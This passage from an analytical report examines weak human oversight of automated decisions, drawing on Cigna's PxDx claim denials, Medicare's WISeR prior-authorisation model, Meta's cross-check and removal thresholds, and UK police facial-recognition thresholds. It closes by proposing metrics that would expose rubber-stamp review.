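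The rules were wrong in at least one case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, then rejected his appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. This is selective feedback again, because the insurer learns about a wrong denial only if someone contests it. A House committee looked at appeals in a different product, Cigna's private Medicare plans, where patients ask for approval before treatment. According to ProPublica's report on the inquiry, patients appealed about one denial in five, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. So out of 100 denials, 16 were found wrong and 4 right, and nobody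 checked the other 80. The true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 16 to 96. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share is presumably well below 80%, but data on appeals alone aren't enough to estimate it.

### A score for speed

Cigna's doctors also review requests for expensive drugs, surgery and hospital stays. Nurses review these requests first and can approve them, but they pass a request to a medical director if they are unsure or think Cigna should deny it.

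Debby Day, who did this work until 2022, told Rucker and Armstrong that her managers cared about her speed and not about whether she was right. The journalists worked out a formula that reproduced the dashboard scores of 87% of the doctors:

score = (cases handled × time allotted per case) / hours worked

A doctor who spends six minutes on each case allotted four minutes scores 67%, even if she spends no time in meetings. Cigna required Day to score at least 70% or risk losing her job.

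Day said she kept finding errors in the nurses' files. One nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip. A doctor who trusted the file would have denied that request in seconds and raised her own score. Day and another former medical director said colleagues called this practice "click and close", because nurses had already drafted the denial.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations, that the dashboard was mainly for planning staff numbers, and that approving everything would be quicker than denying. Day's account is one-sided, but an email and a recorded call support parts of it. In the 2019 email, her boss named transaction volume as a factor in raises and bonuses, and in the call he told her that "we need to get your productivity up".

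Cigna could settle part of this dispute by comparing how often appeals reverse the decisions of its fastest and slowest doctors. Day said that she and others had asked for reversal figures but received no answer.

### What a clinician's decision has to involve

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and California law allowed only a competent licensed clinician to deny a request on those grounds. Cigna argued that it met both conditions because doctors made the final decision.

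The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

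The judge ruled on what the words require and did not determine what Cigna's doctors did, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The 1.2-second figure came from ProPublica's article. The judge also ruled partly for Cigna, dismissing the patients' claims for unpaid benefits and finding that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

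A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. The later *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposes a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's documents may well show how long doctors spent on each claim, but no court has decided that question yet.

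California has meanwhile made its law more specific with the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which since January 2025 has barred AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who decides 50 cases in ten seconds is unlikely to have done this. But unlike the federal rule for cervical smears, the law sets no minimum time and no daily maximum, so an inspector has to prove that the doctor did not consider one of the required factors. A limit on cases per day would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

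### WISeR: paying the company that says no

The US government has since started its own test of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, which rarely required approval before treatment. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model has required such approval for selected services since 1 January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other tools to review the requests. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington as the participating states and gives an end date of December 2031.

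A human clinician must review every denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. But the contractor that employs the clinician earns a percentage of the value of the requests it denies, so it earns less whenever the clinician overrides a proposed denial.

CMS has tried to limit this incentive. Under its payment rules, the contractor gets one payment per patient for each service, however often the provider resubmits the request, and no payment for a denial that is overturned on appeal. The second rule works only if people appeal. Suppose a contractor gets $500 for each denial, and patients or providers appeal a tenth of the denials and win half of those appeals. The contractor then loses only 5% of these fees, even if half of all its denials were wrong.

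Appeals may be rare, because a provider can't appeal a refusal immediately. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that the provider must first perform the service and submit a claim, or skip advance approval and have the claim denied during a review before payment. A hospital that expects a refusal may decide not to perform the operation, which leaves nothing to appeal. A low appeal rate in WISeR's first year would therefore be weak evidence of the quality of its denials. DLA Piper also notes that earlier Medicare audits, for which contractors received contingency fees, led to a large backlog of appeals.

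The early evidence on delay comes from hospitals, which dislike the programme. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises an April 2026 news report that hospital data given to Congress showed longer waits for approval. Some increase is unavoidable where no approval was needed before, so it is more useful to compare the waits with the programme's own time limits. CMS clarified its decision time frames in February, two months after the programme started, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

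Opponents moved against the programme before better data were available. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban it, and according to The Hertel Report, a trade newsletter, Senate Democrats have invoked congressional review of it. For others to judge the programme fairly, CMS would need to publish each contractor's denial rate and the share of proposed denials that its clinicians overrode. It could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

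### Meta's cross-check: posts that stay up while they wait

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a programme called *cross-check* to avoid embarrassing mistakes in moderating posts by certain politicians, celebrities and business partners. When its normal process found a violation in one of these posts, Meta sent the post for further human review and left it online in the meantime. The programme became widely known in 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal.

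The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation, published an opinion in December 2022 on cross-check, a Meta programme that selects posts for human review. Meta had told the Board that decisions on these posts took more than five days on average. The average was 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days. The Board explained that the programme had a backlog because it could select more posts than its reviewers could handle.

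A five-day review is nearly useless for a post that most people see on the first day. If the number of new views halves every day, 97% of all views come before the decision. The content-moderation model in the theory section accounts for this by weighing what a post will lose or gain over its remaining life, but cross-check prioritized posts by who had posted them.

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to hide posts with severe violations while they awaited review, which would make the holding state safer without requiring more reviewers. It also told Meta not to run the programme with a backlog, and not to clear the backlog by raising the threshold so that the system selected fewer posts. This last instruction would have ruled out the method U.S. Bank used with its alert caps.

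In March 2023, Meta agreed to carry out 26 of the recommendations in full or in part and promised to reduce the backlog. It refused to label the accounts that benefited, so outsiders can't easily check whether a particular post stayed up because it was waiting in this queue.

The Board's figures are more trustworthy than a leak in one way, because Meta supplied them itself even though they were unflattering. But Meta also chose what to supply. It gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, although accuracy was the reason for the delay.

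### Meta's higher threshold for removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post. For less serious violations, it would generally act only after a user reported the post. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes.

Raising a confidence threshold normally sends more cases to human reviewers. Meta's change may not, because a post that falls short of the new threshold can stay online without review. Unless a user reports the post, the system's uncertainty has the same effect as a decision to keep it.

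Meta reported in May 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views to about 9, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views to 7 or 8, which Meta attributed to a surge of such posts in March.

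The halving is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that removes fewer posts also makes fewer wrongful removals. Wired found that total removals worldwide had fallen by about a third. If 15 of every 100 removals used to be wrong, a fall to 67 removals with 7.5 wrong would mean 7.5 fewer legitimate posts removed, but also about 25 fewer harmful ones. This comparison is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures, and the amount of harmful material may also have changed. Whether the trade is good depends on what the posts contained, since spam matters less than threats.

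Campaign groups including GLAAD and UltraViolet surveyed about 7,000 users in 2025, and many reported more harmful content. The groups opposed Meta's change and the respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. Meta's figures come from sampling what users see, which is a better method. But Meta also decides what counts as a violation, and it loosened some of its hateful speech rules in the same announcement as the change. To measure its effect, independent researchers would need a random sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds.

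### A police threshold that lasted a month

British police can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches above a minimum score, which works like an alert threshold. Trained staff then examine these matches.

In December 2025, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit at the campaign group Liberty, reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

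Of every 1,000 searches, 420 no longer produced a possible match. The forces treated these as lost leads, but many may have been wrong matches, the problem that prompted the change. The percentages don't show how many. The police could have checked a random sample of the 420 to see how many led to the right person, as in below-threshold testing. They could also have shown those matches to staff with a warning, instead of choosing between two settings for everyone.

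Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory suggest that the errors were more likely to affect Asian and Black people than white people. At one setting, the software returned a wrong match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It also asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use facial recognition. Officials stress that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every possible match. This safeguard matters, but a wrong match from 19 million photographs is likely to resemble the suspect closely, so people find these cases difficult too.

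The banks raised their thresholds to get fewer reviews, while the police lowered theirs to get more. Their incentives are similar, though, because a police force gains from a correct lead, and much of the harm from a wrong one falls on an innocent person.

### Which figures would have exposed the problem

Each organisation could point to a figure that made its system look healthy:

| System | Reassuring figure | More revealing figure |
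|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | 94% of claims paid automatically | Seconds per denied claim, and the doctors' override rate |
| Meta's cross-check | Wrongful removals avoided | Age of the oldest waiting post |
| Police face searches | 56% of searches give a possible match | Record of threshold changes, with the reasons |

Seconds per case is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is only good for catching extremes, since nobody can judge a medical file in one second. Times between two and four minutes are little help in assessing the quality of a review, and in the FDA's study of cervical smears the faster readers were no less accurate. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a file open while they do something else.

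Although the override rate is harder to fake, it is easier to misread. If reviewers reject 1% of a system's suggestions, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking them. Planting cases with known errors among the real ones distinguishes these explanations. A 1% override rate is reassuring if reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors, but not if they catch 5%.

An average can hide a long delay. If 99 posts each wait one day and one waits 222, the average is only about three days. The age of the oldest case would show the problem at once, but a manager can lower that number by closing old cases without examining them, so the reason for each closure should also be recorded.

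A threshold log should record the expected errors from each change as well as dates and settings. For the police change of October 2024, which the public learned of more than a year later, the entry might truthfully have read "threshold restored, more leads", which sounds like an improvement. The entry should also give the expected number of additional wrong matches, the groups most affected and the name of the person who accepted those errors. Someone outside the unit should approve the change beforehand, as at a bank.
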